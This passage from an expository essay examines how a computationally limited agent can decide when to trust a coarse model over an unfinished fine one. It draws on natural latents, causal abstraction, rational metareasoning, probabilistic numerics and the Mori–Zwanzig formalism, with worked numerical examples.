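A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring either chunk gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the particles in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in the other.

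The idea of the proof is that Bob's latent must also account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Since Alice can recover Λ from either of them, Λ is part of what they share, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob can choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's guarantee holds for every possible Bob only if she can recover Λ from each of them separately.

If Bob's latent is the fine model's description of the system, the theorem implies that this description will contain the coarse variable, even if nobody has yet invented the fine theory. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this result to check whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

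Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and here the theorem is robust. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once the mediating latent is known. Let ε_red be the uncertainty that remains about the redundant latent after seeing only one of the two observables. Then anyone who knows the mediating latent is left with at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The two batches usually have the same majority, and ε_red comes to 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

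These figures are averages over all the coins Carol might have. Most of the 0.058 bits comes from coins whose bias is near a half, and if the bias is almost exactly a half, she can learn almost nothing from the second batch about the majority in the first. A coarse variable can pass the approximate test with a very small error and still be useless for the agent's particular coin. The bound also gets worse as the number of observables grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables, which probably gives a much tighter result than treating each roll separately.

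To apply the test, Alice needs the joint probabilities of the observables and her latent. She also has to assume that Bob's model gives the observables the same probabilities as hers. That is reasonable if they have both watched the same gas for years, but an agent comparing a coarse model with an unfinished fine one does not yet know whether the two models agree on those probabilities.

#### Interventions

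A summary that is fine for prediction may be no use for planning. An agent that plans has to ask what would happen if it changed something, and *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* accordingly requires that such questions about the map correspond to the same questions about the territory. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern are among those who have turned this requirement into a formal theory of *causal abstraction*. Write i for an intervention on the fine model, F_i for the fine outcome under it, τ for the function that summarises fine outcomes, and ω(i) for the matching intervention on the coarse model G. The coarse model is a causal abstraction if

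τ(F_i) = G_ω(i)

for every intervention the agent allows. The form is the same as in Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for exact coarse models, with interventions added.

Suppose five switches in the row are on and the agent wants seven on. Turning on any two more has the same effect on the meter. The lamp changes only if the tenth switch is one of the two, so "set S to 7" determines what happens to the meter but not to the lamp.

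Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied the idea to neural networks. They take an internal value that the network computed for one input, insert it into a run on another input, and compare the output with the coarse model's prediction. Each comparison requires a completed run of the fine model, which is practical for a network that runs in a fraction of a second but impossible for an agent that can't finish even one run.

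#### Closure

Rosas and colleagues, in *Software in the natural world* (2024), ask when a natural system has a level that works like software. A programmer can control a computer by changing its code, without knowing the paths of individual electrons. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes this as *causal closure*, meaning that someone can control the system at the coarse level without lower-level knowledge. *Informational closure* means that predicting the coarse level requires no detail from below it. Rosas and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent.

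The rule of thumb for Life that tracks only the share of live cells lacks this property. Three live cells in a row turn into another row of three at the next step, while three live cells scattered far apart all die. Both patterns start with the same number of live cells, so that number alone isn't enough to predict the next one. The paired cells of rule 128 have the property because they follow a rule of their own.

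*Computational closure* is a weaker condition. It uses the ε-machine, a device that groups all histories that lead to the same predictions and records how one group follows another. A coarse level is computationally closed if merging groups in the fine level's ε-machine produces the coarse level's ε-machine. A level can meet this condition even when fine detail would improve predictions about it, so an agent that wants to replace its fine model needs informational closure.

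Checking either kind of closure takes a lot of knowledge. The agent has to know which fine histories lead to which coarse futures, and that is much of what it would learn from the fine model if it could run it. The problem hardly arises with real software, because engineers designed the hardware to keep the levels separate, but the weather has no such design.

### Finding out where the class ends

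The main objection to the second view is that, to show a summary is good enough for some question, the agent has to compare P(Y|S) with P(Y|X), which is the fine model's prediction. An agent that could compute P(Y|X) would not need the summary. Wentworth acknowledges the difficulty, and his list of problems that a theory of abstraction must solve begins with working out which questions a given map can answer.

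The objection is too strong as stated. To certify a class of questions, an agent needs some consequences of the fine model, but not necessarily the answer to the question it is about to ask. In the example of the two stars, a few lines of algebra show that the relative error of the coarse pull is about 3/d² when d is large. This covers every large distance without any simulation. Similarly, in Wentworth's example, someone who watches a cartographer measure street lengths and walk past the potholes learns what the map is good for without checking it against the city. But both examples depend on an insight into how the coarse model relates to the detail, and no comparable formula is readily available for the share of live cells in Life.

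The other reply is that the agent can learn the class from observation. People relied on the gas laws long before anyone derived them from the motion of molecules. They measured pressure, volume and temperature, and found where the laws held and where they failed. An agent can do the same with any coarse model whose predictions it can check. It can also test for redundancy directly by putting thermometers at both ends of the container.

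This reply is right about how people came to trust most of their coarse models, but it gives up some of what made the second view attractive. Observations compare the coarse model with the world, so they show that it agrees with the fine model only if the fine model is also accurate. They also cover only the questions the agent has tried, and to extend them to a new question, the agent has to judge that the question is of the same kind. The trader in the earlier market who followed the coarse model on crowded Life patterns and the truncated run on sparse ones was learning a class of safe questions in this way, and the theorems about that market guaranteed nothing about any particular day. Without an independent reason to draw the boundary of that class in one place rather than another, the second view has to rely on the first.

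Some coarse models can be used to predict when they will fail. Wentworth notes that the point-mass model of stars stops working when two stars come close enough for tidal forces to tear them apart. An astronomer can use the same model to predict that two stars are on course to meet, and so know in advance when to stop using it. But she can't use it to predict that a star will explode, because the explosion depends on the star's interior, which the model leaves out.

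The class of questions a model is right about can also shrink because people use the model. If enough drivers follow a traffic map's advice to take a quiet road, the road fills up and the map is wrong. Checking the map's accuracy before drivers began to follow it would not have revealed this problem. Wentworth suggests that the mapmakers could choose at random among several good routes for each driver, so that the advice doesn't send too many drivers down the same road.

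## Third view: choosing a level is a decision about how much to compute

A driver whose map shows one route at 20 minutes and another at an hour can set off without checking those estimates, because no likely error would change her choice. On the third view, an agent with a coarse prediction and an unfinished fine one should likewise ask whether more work on the fine model is worth the extra computation. It can often answer that without settling which level is right.

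This view requires probabilities that change when an agent thinks, which the statistician I. J. Good called *dynamic probabilities*. A chess player may give a move a 30% chance of winning at first glance and an 80% chance after ten minutes of analysis, although she has seen no new evidence. A logically omniscient player would have known the result of the analysis from the start, so she would gain nothing by thinking.

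For everyone else, deciding whether to calculate is much like deciding whether to buy information. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, analyses reasoning about one's own reasoning this way. He quotes Alan Turing's remark that a logical system permits a very large number of next steps at every stage, all of them sound, and that choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one.

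### The value of a computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the theory back to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and Good separately proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Good had chess programs in mind. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the proposal into *rational metareasoning* in the late 1980s. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they treat each step of a search as a decision, just like an action in the world.

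Let u(a) be the value that the agent now expects from action a, and u'(a) the value it will expect after a computation C. The *value of the computation* is

E[max u'(a)] − max u(a) − cost(C),

where each maximum runs over the available actions. The first term is the expected value of the action the agent will choose after computing, the second is the value of the action it would choose now, and the third is the price of the computation in the same units.

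Suppose coarse estimates put action A at 10 and action B at 9, and a fine computation would show that B is really worth either 5 or 13, with equal chance. The agent would take A and get 10 in the first case, and switch to B and get 13 in the second. The computation raises the expected value of the agent's choice from 10 to 11.5, so it is worth 1.5 to the agent. If it could only show that B is worth 8 or 10, it would be worth nothing, because the agent could do no better than A's 10 either way.

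Either computation would show the agent exactly what the fine model implies about B and that the coarse estimate of 9 was wrong, but only the first can improve the decision.

Errors in the fine model reduce the value of running it. Suppose the agent trusts the fine model only enough to move its estimate of B halfway from 9 to the run's output. An output of 13 then raises the estimate to 11, and an output of 5 lowers it to 7. Choosing the better option after the run has an expected value of 10.5, so the same run is worth only 0.5. An agent that mistakes model error for computation error will therefore use too much computation on long runs.

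Not counting the resources it uses, a computation never has negative value in this scheme, because the agent can always ignore the result. This assumes that the agent's present estimate is the average of the estimates it expects to have later, as 9 is the average of 5 and 13. Even logical inductors gain this property only in the long run.

The value of refining one estimate also depends on the alternatives. Hay and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. If the known value is 0, the agent would take the second action, which has an expected value of 1. Computing the first action's exact value raises the expected value of the agent's choice by 0.25, while computing the second's adds nothing, since the agent would take the second action whatever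 the result. If the known value is 1, computing the first still adds 0.25, but computing the second now adds 0.375, because the agent can take the third action if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. So the agent can't decide which model to run further from a score that depends only on a model and its record.

This improves on asking which level to trust, but it addresses a narrower question. The formula takes the estimates of 10 and 9 as given, so the agent still has to get them elsewhere, perhaps from a market of models or a well-tested summary. The formula also requires a specific decision. A weather service that publishes a forecast for thousands of strangers doesn't know what each of them will do with it, so it can only guess what another hour of simulation is worth to them.

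### When to stop

Many computations give usable answers before they finish, so the agent has to choose when to stop. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz proposed using knowledge of how quickly a method's answers improve to balance the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result.

For example, suppose a program refines a diagnosis while the patient waits. After t minutes, the remaining imprecision causes an average of 16/t units of harm through worse treatment, and each minute of delay causes 1 unit. The total harm is 8 + 2 = 10 units if the program stops after two minutes, 4 + 4 = 8 after four, and 2 + 8 = 10 after eight. Four minutes is best, even though the diagnosis is still imprecise. The curve 16/t has to come from earlier cases, so the agent is again relying on a record, this time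 of how fast the method improves.

Hay and colleagues prove a general limit on how much an agent should compute. If each step of computation subtracts c from the agent's payoff, the best policy takes at most V/c steps on average, where V is the gain, before any deduction, from learning the exact value of every action. If V is 1.5, as in the example of A and B, and each step subtracts 0.1, the limit is 15 steps on average.

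A particular run can go on longer. In another of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, and the other has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, each equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option at a small cost. After one success and one failure, it is as uncertain as when it began, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. Successes and failures can keep cancelling until the total cost of simulating exceeds what the decision was worth, even though the agent made no mistake at any step.

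The limit is firmer if every success rate for the second option is equally likely at the start. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts c from the reward, the best policy then never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01. Each new simulation shifts the average result by less and less, until no single result can shift it enough to justify running another.

### Deciding how to decide

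Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Suppose the fine run in the first example uses up 1 unit of value, leaving a net gain of 0.5, but working out that gain uses up 0.7. The agent would have done better to take action A at once, but to find that out in advance, it would have had to work out whether to evaluate the run, which also uses up some value. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the regress problem, in which taking an agent's limits into account produces a series of ever higher-order decision problems.

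Deciding what to compute can take a lot of computation even at the first level. Good defined a "type II" rational agent as one that maximises expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), object that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the problem those computations are supposed to solve. For example, a chess program that had to find the ideal search for every move might run out of time before it started searching.

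One response is to look only one step ahead, treating each computation as if it were the last before the agent acts. This takes little computation, but it goes wrong when only several steps together can change the decision. Suppose A is worth 10 and B has an estimate of 8. A fine run on B has two halves. Each half moves the estimate up or down by 2 with equal chance and uses computing time worth 0.1. The first half can raise B to 10 at most, which is no better than A, so an agent looking one step ahead chooses A without running it. But if the agent ran the first half, and ran the second only after a rise, it would find B worth 12 a quarter of the time. It would gain 0.5 on average, using computing time worth 0.15 on average.

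Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours some computation, the best policy computes too, so the rule can err only by stopping too soon. They also propose a better rule, called "blinkered". The agent considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time, so in the example it would see that both halves of the run on B might be worth having. On test problems with 25 options, the blinkered rule clearly did best of the methods they compared, even after they subtracted a penalty for sampling. Agents using the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change their choice, and stopped improving.

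Russell and Subramanian respond more radically by asking which program would do best overall on a given machine in a given kind of environment. They call an agent with such a program *bounded-optimal*. The designer looks for a good program once, so the agent doesn't have to justify each deliberation separately. Russell and Subramanian prove that such programs can be built for a simple class of machines and illustrate the method with a model of automated mail sorting.

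An engineer could apply the same idea to a coarse and a fine model by adopting a fixed rule, such as running the fine simulation whenever the two best coarse values are within 2 of each other. She could try several thresholds on past decisions and keep the one that gave the best results after accounting for the computation it used. The rule will sometimes waste a run or skip one she needed, but applying it takes almost no computation.

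This ends the regress for the agent, but it moves the hard work to the designer, who has to know what decisions the agent will face. It resembles a strategy that *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* reviews, which is to judge behaviour by whether the deliberation behind it was rational. The engineer's rule may be the best available and still give the wrong answer about her current simulation.

### Forecasting a computation before running it

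The formula also needs a probability for each result the computation might give. In the first example, the agent knew in advance that the fine run would show either 5 or 13. If it had expected 8 or 10 instead, its average for B would still have been 9, but it would have valued the run at zero. The value of the run depends on how far the coarse estimate is likely to be from the exact fine output, and an agent that doesn't know this can't use the formula to choose a level.

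It does need less than a full answer. Only results above 10 matter to the choice, so the agent can ignore how the possibilities below 10 are spread. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), uses the continuous version of this calculation for the board game Othello. If the best move so far has value α, and p(x) is the probability density for a rival move's value after some further search, the expected gain is

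∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α.

In the example, this is half of 13 − 10, or 1.5. Russell based the forecasts on statistics about how the values of Othello positions had varied in earlier searches. His program also detects positions whose values cannot affect the choice of move and skips them without any forecast.

Russell tested the program against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and discards lines of play that cannot affect its choice. Both programs scored positions with the same function. Against alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, about one-sixtieth of the 4,640,323 that alpha-beta examined. Eight games are too few to say much about playing strength, and the position counts leave out the time spent choosing which positions to examine. Still, a sixtyfold saving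 is unlikely to be luck. Russell and Wefald had already found a similar advantage with an earlier program, even though they showed that the one-step assumption behind it was "untenable in general".

Hay and colleagues had no such forecasts for Go. Their program estimates a move's value by averaging the results of many randomised games, so they used a theorem about averages to put an upper limit on the chance that more games would reverse the ranking of two moves. If more simulation looks not worth the computation even at this upper limit, the program moves and saves its unused simulations for later turns.

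Hay and colleagues compared this method with UCT, a rule for choosing simulations that comes from the theory of slot machines. A gambler loses money on a bad machine, so she has reason to avoid machines that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT avoids unpromising moves too much. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the new method won 64% of games against UCT. They had tuned the stopping threshold by experiment, and part of the gain came from saving simulations for later turns. The method also relies on every simulation being a fresh random sample of the same quantity, so it offers no comparable limit on how much the last 900 steps of a Life run will change the result of the first 100.

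The agent can also learn the value of computations from experience. Russell suggests measuring how much each kind of computation has improved decisions, but warns that this requires knowing which features of a situation matter. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for learning these values. Looking one step ahead tends to underestimate the value of a computation, and the value of perfect information tends to overestimate it, so the method learns from practice where the true value lies between the two. It came close to the best possible performance on three kinds of problem: when to stop computing, how to divide computation between options, and how to plan. It was also useful in an emergency-management scenario, after counting the time it spent deciding what to compute.

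Experience alone may not correct a mistaken learned forecast. An agent that wrongly expects a fine run to give 8 or 10 will see no reason to run it, and so will never discover that the answer was 13. The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues guards against this by giving every hypothesis a small allowance for further tests. An agent that chooses its computations by their value could likewise run some that look worthless now, because they might improve its later forecasts. To decide how many such runs to make, it would need a probability that its present forecasts are wrong.

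## Can a wrong model be told apart from an unfinished computation?

An agent doesn't need to tell a wrong model from an unfinished computation if it only wants to know how far to trust its models. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, a simulation whose estimates are too high loses wealth whether its equations are wrong or its runs are too short. But an agent that wants to improve a particular model has to know which error it has, because more computing won't fix a wrong equation, and rewriting the equation is a poor fix for a run that stopped early.

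### Euler's method with a few steps

In some calculations the agent can separate the error due to a wrong model from the error due to an unfinished computation quite well. For example, the equation y' = y with y(0) = 1 describes a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its size. Its exact value at t = 1 is e, about 2.718. If the agent can only approximate this value, it can use Euler's method, which treats the growth rate as constant during each step, so a step of length h multiplies y by 1 + h. Two steps give 1.5² = 2.25, and four give 1.25⁴ ≈ 2.441.

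When the steps are short, halving their length roughly halves the error. If the error is E with two steps and E/2 with four, the two results differ by E/2, which is also the error that remains. The agent can therefore estimate the remaining error without knowing the exact answer. Here the estimate is 2.441 − 2.25 = 0.191, and the actual error is 0.277.

| Steps | Result | Estimated remaining error | True remaining error |
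|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.441 | 0.191 | 0.277 |
| 8 | 2.566 | 0.124 | 0.152 |
| 16 | 2.638 | 0.072 | 0.080 |

Suppose a measurement reads 2.70, which is 0.259 above the four-step result. The agent would attribute 0.191 of this gap to the computation and the other 0.07 or so to the model. It would be right that most of the gap is computation error, but wrong about the direction of the model's error, because the exact solution is 0.018 above the measurement. The table shows that this split is unreliable because the halving rule does not hold yet. Under that rule, each estimate would be half the one before, but 0.124 is about two thirds of 0.191.

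The method works because the agent can do more computation without changing the equation, which reduces the computation error but not the model error. If the measurement were 3.00, the gap between it and the computed value would be 0.56 after 4 steps, 0.43 after 8 and 0.36 after 16, and would level off at 0.28 as the number of steps increased.

Numerical analysts call this way of combining results *Richardson extrapolation*. *A Bulirsch-Stoer algorithm using Gaussian processes* (2019) describes a variant that fits a curve to the results at several step lengths and takes its value at length zero. A parabola through the results for two, four and eight steps gives 2.709. This is much closer to e than the result of a single run of 16 steps, although the three runs take only 14 steps in total.

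Large simulations are harder because they have several sources of numerical error, such as a grid in space and a step in time. *Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation* (2024) puts an error bar on the extrapolated value, but it needs a formula for how fast the error can shrink. *Sparse Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the number of runs this method needs appears to grow exponentially with the number of sources of error.

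### Fitting a model to its own computation error

An agent that does not distinguish a wrong model from an unfinished computation can make a good model worse. Suppose it does not know the growth rate a in y' = ay, and chooses a so that four Euler steps reproduce the measured 2.70. It gets 1.127, whereas fitting the exact solution would have given 0.993. The higher value compensates for the error of the Euler steps, so if the agent later solves the equation accurately with a = 1.127, it will predict 3.09 instead of 2.70.

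Engineers often add a correction term instead of changing the constants. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes a widely used version in which a single term, learned from measurements, corrects for both wrong physics and numerical error. This resembles judging a model by its record, and it works as long as the amount of computation stays the same. But a correction of 0.259 learned with four steps changes the sixteen-step result to 2.90, which is worse than no correction.

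Agents that fit a model with too coarse a solver also tend to be too sure of the result, as *Probability Measures for Numerical Solutions of Differential Equations* (Conrad, Girolami and colleagues, 2015) shows. The paper's remedy is to add a small random number to every step and run the solver many times. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the solution is. For Euler's method, the variance of the random number is proportional to h³, where h is the step size. *Probabilistic Numerical Methods for Partial Differential Equations and Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2016) similarly accounts for numerical error, which made its estimates of a model's constants less certain where that error was large.

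Randomising the steps does not correct every error. In the example, the randomised runs with four steps still average 2.441, because the added numbers average zero, while Euler's method always falls short on this equation. Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that a step that is much too long can introduce a systematic bias. A step length that is adequate for one value of a constant may be too long for another. In the example, sixteen Euler steps miss the exact answer by 3% when a is 1 and by 22% when a is 3. Because of this variation, *Bayesian Solution Uncertainty Quantification for Differential Equations* (2013) advises modelling the error unless one is reasonably sure it is negligible throughout.

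### Error bars for calculations

These methods belong to *probabilistic numerics*, which assigns a probability distribution to the unknown result of a calculation. In what they called a call to arms for the field, *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) point out that numerical programs already estimate their errors as they run, but only informally. A program can use an estimate such as 0.191 to decide when to stop, but another program cannot use it as a variance. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017) explain when a distribution over a calculation's result is a proper Bayesian answer, and how to pass it along a chain of calculations.

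Hennig and colleagues illustrate the approach with the area under the curve exp(−sin²(3x) − x²). A computer can find the height of this curve at any point in nanoseconds, but the area has no simple formula. The trapezoid rule computes some heights, joins them with straight lines and measures the area underneath. The result is exactly the area a Bayesian would estimate from those heights with a prior that favours continuous but jagged curves. The same prior gives an error bar for the estimate.

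This curve is much smoother than a typical curve under the prior, so the true error shrinks faster than the error bar does. A prior that favours very smooth curves gives a better estimate and a more suitable error bar. But when Hennig and colleagues applied that prior to a jagged curve, the error bar was much too small. So an agent needs a model of its own calculation to get a distribution for its computation error, and that model can be wrong too.

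### Limited data and limited computation

The most developed attempt to account for unfinished computation concerns *Gaussian processes*, a method for learning an unknown function from measurements. The user chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at any two points should be correlated. The method then gives a prediction with an error bar at every point. With n measurements, exact predictions require solving n linear equations in n unknowns, and the work grows as n³. For large n, people use approximations and usually treat the approximate error bars as exact.

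Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, instead treat the solution of those equations as uncertain until the computer has finished finding it. Their algorithm starts with a prior over the n unknown weights and repeats three operations:

1. It computes the residual, which is the part of the measurements that the current weights fail to reproduce.
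2. It chooses an *action*, a list of n numbers that determines how much each measurement counts in this round, and takes the corresponding weighted sum of the residual.
3. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, with that sum as the evidence.

After at most n rounds with independent actions, the weights are exact. Let k₀ be the variance at some point before any measurements, **k** the list of covariances between that point and the measured ones, and K the matrix of covariances among the measurements, including their noise. The algorithm builds up an approximation C to the inverse of K. The variance at the point is then

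(k₀ − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**) + **k**ᵀ(K⁻¹ − C)**k** = k₀ − **k**ᵀC**k**.

The first part is the *mathematical uncertainty*, which comes from having limited data and would remain even with unlimited computation. The second is the *computational uncertainty*, which falls to zero as C approaches K⁻¹.

An agent is estimating a number with prior variance 1 from two measurements, each with noise variance 1. The exact calculation leaves a variance of 1/3. If the agent has processed only the first measurement, the variance is 1/2, of which 1/3 is mathematical and 1/6 computational. With an action that weighted both measurements equally, the agent would have reached 1/3 in a single round. Stopping early here is equivalent to reading only part of the data, which is why ordinary statistics can handle it neatly.

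Both parts contain K⁻¹, which takes more computation than the agent can do, and it cancels only in their sum. The agent can therefore get the total with little computation, but it would have to finish the calculation to learn exactly how the total divides between the two parts.

Neither part of the total uncertainty measures whether the model is wrong. Mathematical uncertainty is uncertainty about the function, assuming that the kernel suits it. Wenger and colleagues prove that the total, scaled by a measure of the function's size, is a tight bound on the worst error, but only for functions in the class that the kernel defines.

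The tests used standard datasets with between 5,287 and 57,247 training points. The new method made the same predictions as a popular program based on conjugate gradients, a fast way of solving linear equations, and its error bars were almost as good with half the computation. The tests also compared it with SVGP, which summarises the data by a smaller set of chosen points. Given the same chosen points, the new method predicted better on every dataset once there were more than a few points, even though the settings had been tuned for SVGP. However, the two methods did not have equal computing budgets, because the new method's computation grows as n² and SVGP's only as n.

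### Later computation-aware methods

In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the computation scale linearly with the number of data points. On 1.8 million points, their method was about as accurate as SVGP and took 4 hours 33 minutes, compared with 5 hours 8 minutes for SVGP. On a road dataset with 391,387 points, its typical error was 0.159, compared with 0.277 for SVGP, in about the same time. An older approximation did better on a set of bicycle-hire records.

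They also found that SVGP typically attributes more of the variation in the data to measurement noise than the other methods. An analyst who relied on it could blame noisy instruments for errors caused by the approximation. The new method reduces this problem, but its guarantee against overconfidence holds only for fixed settings, and here the program learns them from the data.

Error bars for a computation can also be too wide. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde, Adil and Cockayne, 2024) points out that the most common version of computation-aware Gaussian processes gives predictions much closer to the truth than its error bars suggest. That version chooses its actions by conjugate gradients, so the actions depend on the answer, but the Bayesian update treats them as if they did not. The paper replaces conjugate gradients with an older solver, Gauss–Seidel, and proves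 that the resulting error bars are calibrated if the data come from the assumed model.

The calibration test used 1,000 simulated problems, stopping after five iterations on each. If the error bars are right, the true values should fall evenly across the predicted distributions. A test for evenness gave a p-value of 0.67 for the new version and 0.0084 for the common one. The new version also did reasonably well on global temperature records, where the proof does not apply. Calibration matters here because an agent that overstates its computational uncertainty can keep a bad model indefinitely by attributing every error to the unfinished computation.

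*Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) extends the idea from solving linear equations to computing functions of matrices. It also describes an older alternative, a solver called ULISSE that runs for a random number of extra steps. ULISSE gives the later steps more weight to make up for the runs that stop before reaching them, so its average over many runs is the exact solution. This turns an unknown bias into noise, which an agent can measure by repeating the run.

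### Calculations that do not settle

All of these methods need either a known rate of convergence or a prior over the answer that suits the problem. Chaotic systems make the first hard to use. Toyota and Miyatake (2025), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Parameter and Discretization Error Uncertainties in ODE Models*, name them among the cases in which accurate numerical solutions remain difficult. Suppose small errors in a simulation double with every simulated day. An error of one part in a million is then as large as the system itself after 20 days, and halving the initial error gains only one more day. Beyond that point, runs with 1,000 and 2,000 steps give unrelated states, and their difference no longer estimates the remaining error. (Long-run averages may still settle, so the agent may be able to separate the errors for the climate but not for the weather on a given date.)

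Searches can be worse, because the running answer may not change until it flips. Suppose an agent asks whether 61y² + 1 is ever a perfect square for a positive whole number y. It finds no such y in the first million values, and still none after two million. Comparing the two results, as in the Euler example, gives an estimated error of zero. But the answer is yes, and the smallest such y is 226,153,980.

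The agent could do better by reasoning about squares. They become rarer in a regular way, which suggests very roughly a 4% chance of success each time the agent doubles the length of the search. That is a sensible reason to doubt the "no", but it comes from an argument about numbers rather than from the behaviour of the run.

The digits of π raise the same difficulty. An agent partway through computing the 87,653rd digit may have no better idea what the digit is than when it started.

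### Duhem's problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis on its own. Physicists derive a prediction O from a theory H together with auxiliary assumptions A, for example about their instruments. If O turns out false, logic tells them only that H or A is false. An agent that cannot finish its calculations relies on a further assumption, C, that the number it computed is close to what H and A imply. Its reasoning has the form

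if H and A and C, then O,

and when O fails it can always keep all of its physics and give up C.

In the 1740s, astronomers had to decide whether Newton's law of gravity was wrong or their calculations from it were incomplete. The point where the Moon is farthest from the Earth moves once round the sky in about nine years, but Alexis Clairaut calculated from Newton's law that it should take about eighteen. In 1747 he proposed adding a term to the law. Two years later he carried his approximation further, found that the terms he had neglected accounted for most of the missing motion, and withdrew the proposal.

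Clairaut could test C without new observations of the Moon, an advantage over H and A. It makes sense to check the calculation before changing the physics. But he had neglected those terms because he expected them to be small, so his trust in C rested on a false assumption about the calculation.

More observations do not necessarily help. Smyl divides the total error of a simulation into parts due to wrong physics, wrong constants and numerical approximation, but warns that the division is "not unique in practice" and that data can determine only certain combinations of the parts. Toyota and Miyatake estimate numerical error and the model's constants together from observations. Their method allows for numerical error and measurement noise but has no term for a wrong equation, so the effect of a wrong equation could be mistaken for numerical error. The agent could check for this by repeating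 the analysis with shorter steps, since the error from a wrong equation would not shrink.

An agent halfway through a search has no step length to shorten, so to decide how far to trust C, it needs evidence from outside the run, such as how often the answer changed later in similar searches.

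## Can what a coarse model omits be known cheaply?

The variables a coarse model omits influence the ones it keeps. An agent that could work out this influence with little computation could correct the coarse model, or at least know how far to trust it, without finishing a run of the fine model. Statistical physics has an exact formula for the influence, but evaluating it usually takes as much computation as running the fine model.

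### Dropping one variable

Suppose the fine model has two variables that follow

dx/dt = −x + y,

dy/dt = x − ky,

and the agent only cares about x. If it treats x as known, it can solve the second equation for y:

y(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−kt) y(0).

Putting this into the first equation gives

dx/dt = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−kt) y(0).

This equation is exact, and the dropped variable y appears in it only through its starting value, y(0). The first term depends on the present value of x. The integral is a *memory* of earlier values of x, which affect x now through their effect on y. The last term depends on y(0), so an agent that doesn't know y(0) has to treat that term as *noise*.

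An equation with a memory is awkward to solve, so the agent wants to replace the integral with something simpler. If k is 10, most of the weight in the integral falls on the last 0.2 time units, when x was close to its present value. The weights add up to 1/10, so the integral is roughly x/10 and the equation becomes dx/dt = −0.9x. The approximation works well, since x in the full system decays at a rate of 0.890 after a brief initial adjustment.

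If k is 1, the weights add up to 1 and the same shortcut gives dx/dt = 0, which keeps x constant. But if x starts at 1 and y at 0, the exact solution is x = (1 + e^(−2t))/2, which falls towards 1/2. The shortcut assumes the memory is at full strength from the start, before y has had time to build up.

The agent could have foreseen this without solving the full system. If x is near 1, the shortcut initially overstates the memory term by about e^(−kt)/k, which adds up over time to 1/k². That is 0.01 when k is 10, but 1 when k is 1, which is as large as x itself. (The actual losses are 0.012 and 0.5.)

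The agent also can't reliably check the shortcut by refining it to allow for the rate at which x was changing and seeing how much the result changes. With k = 10, the refinement moves the decay rate from 0.9 to 0.891, a reassuringly small change. With k = 1, the refined version still predicts that x stays constant, so the refinement changes nothing even though the prediction is off by a factor of two.

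The noise term can matter just as much. With k = 1, x always ends up at the average of x(0) and y(0). If both start at 1, x stays constant, but if x starts at 1 and y at −1, x falls to zero. An agent that doesn't know y(0) can't predict where x will end up, however well it models the memory term.

### The general identity

The *Mori–Zwanzig formalism*, named after the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, extends this result to nonlinear systems with any number of variables. If x̂ stands for the variables the agent keeps, then

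dx̂/dt = R(x̂(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(x̂(s), t−s) ds + F(t),

where R depends on the present state, K is the *memory kernel* and F is the noise.

To get these terms, the agent first chooses a *projection*, a rule that turns any function of the full state into a function of the kept variables alone. It might set the dropped variables to zero, or average over them given the values of the kept ones. Applying the projection to the fine equations gives R. The remainder evolves by the *orthogonal dynamics*, which are the fine equations with the part that depends on the kept variables removed at every instant. Their solution is F, and K follows from F. In the two-variable example, y decays on its own at rate k under the orthogonal dynamics, so the weights in the memory were a simple exponential.

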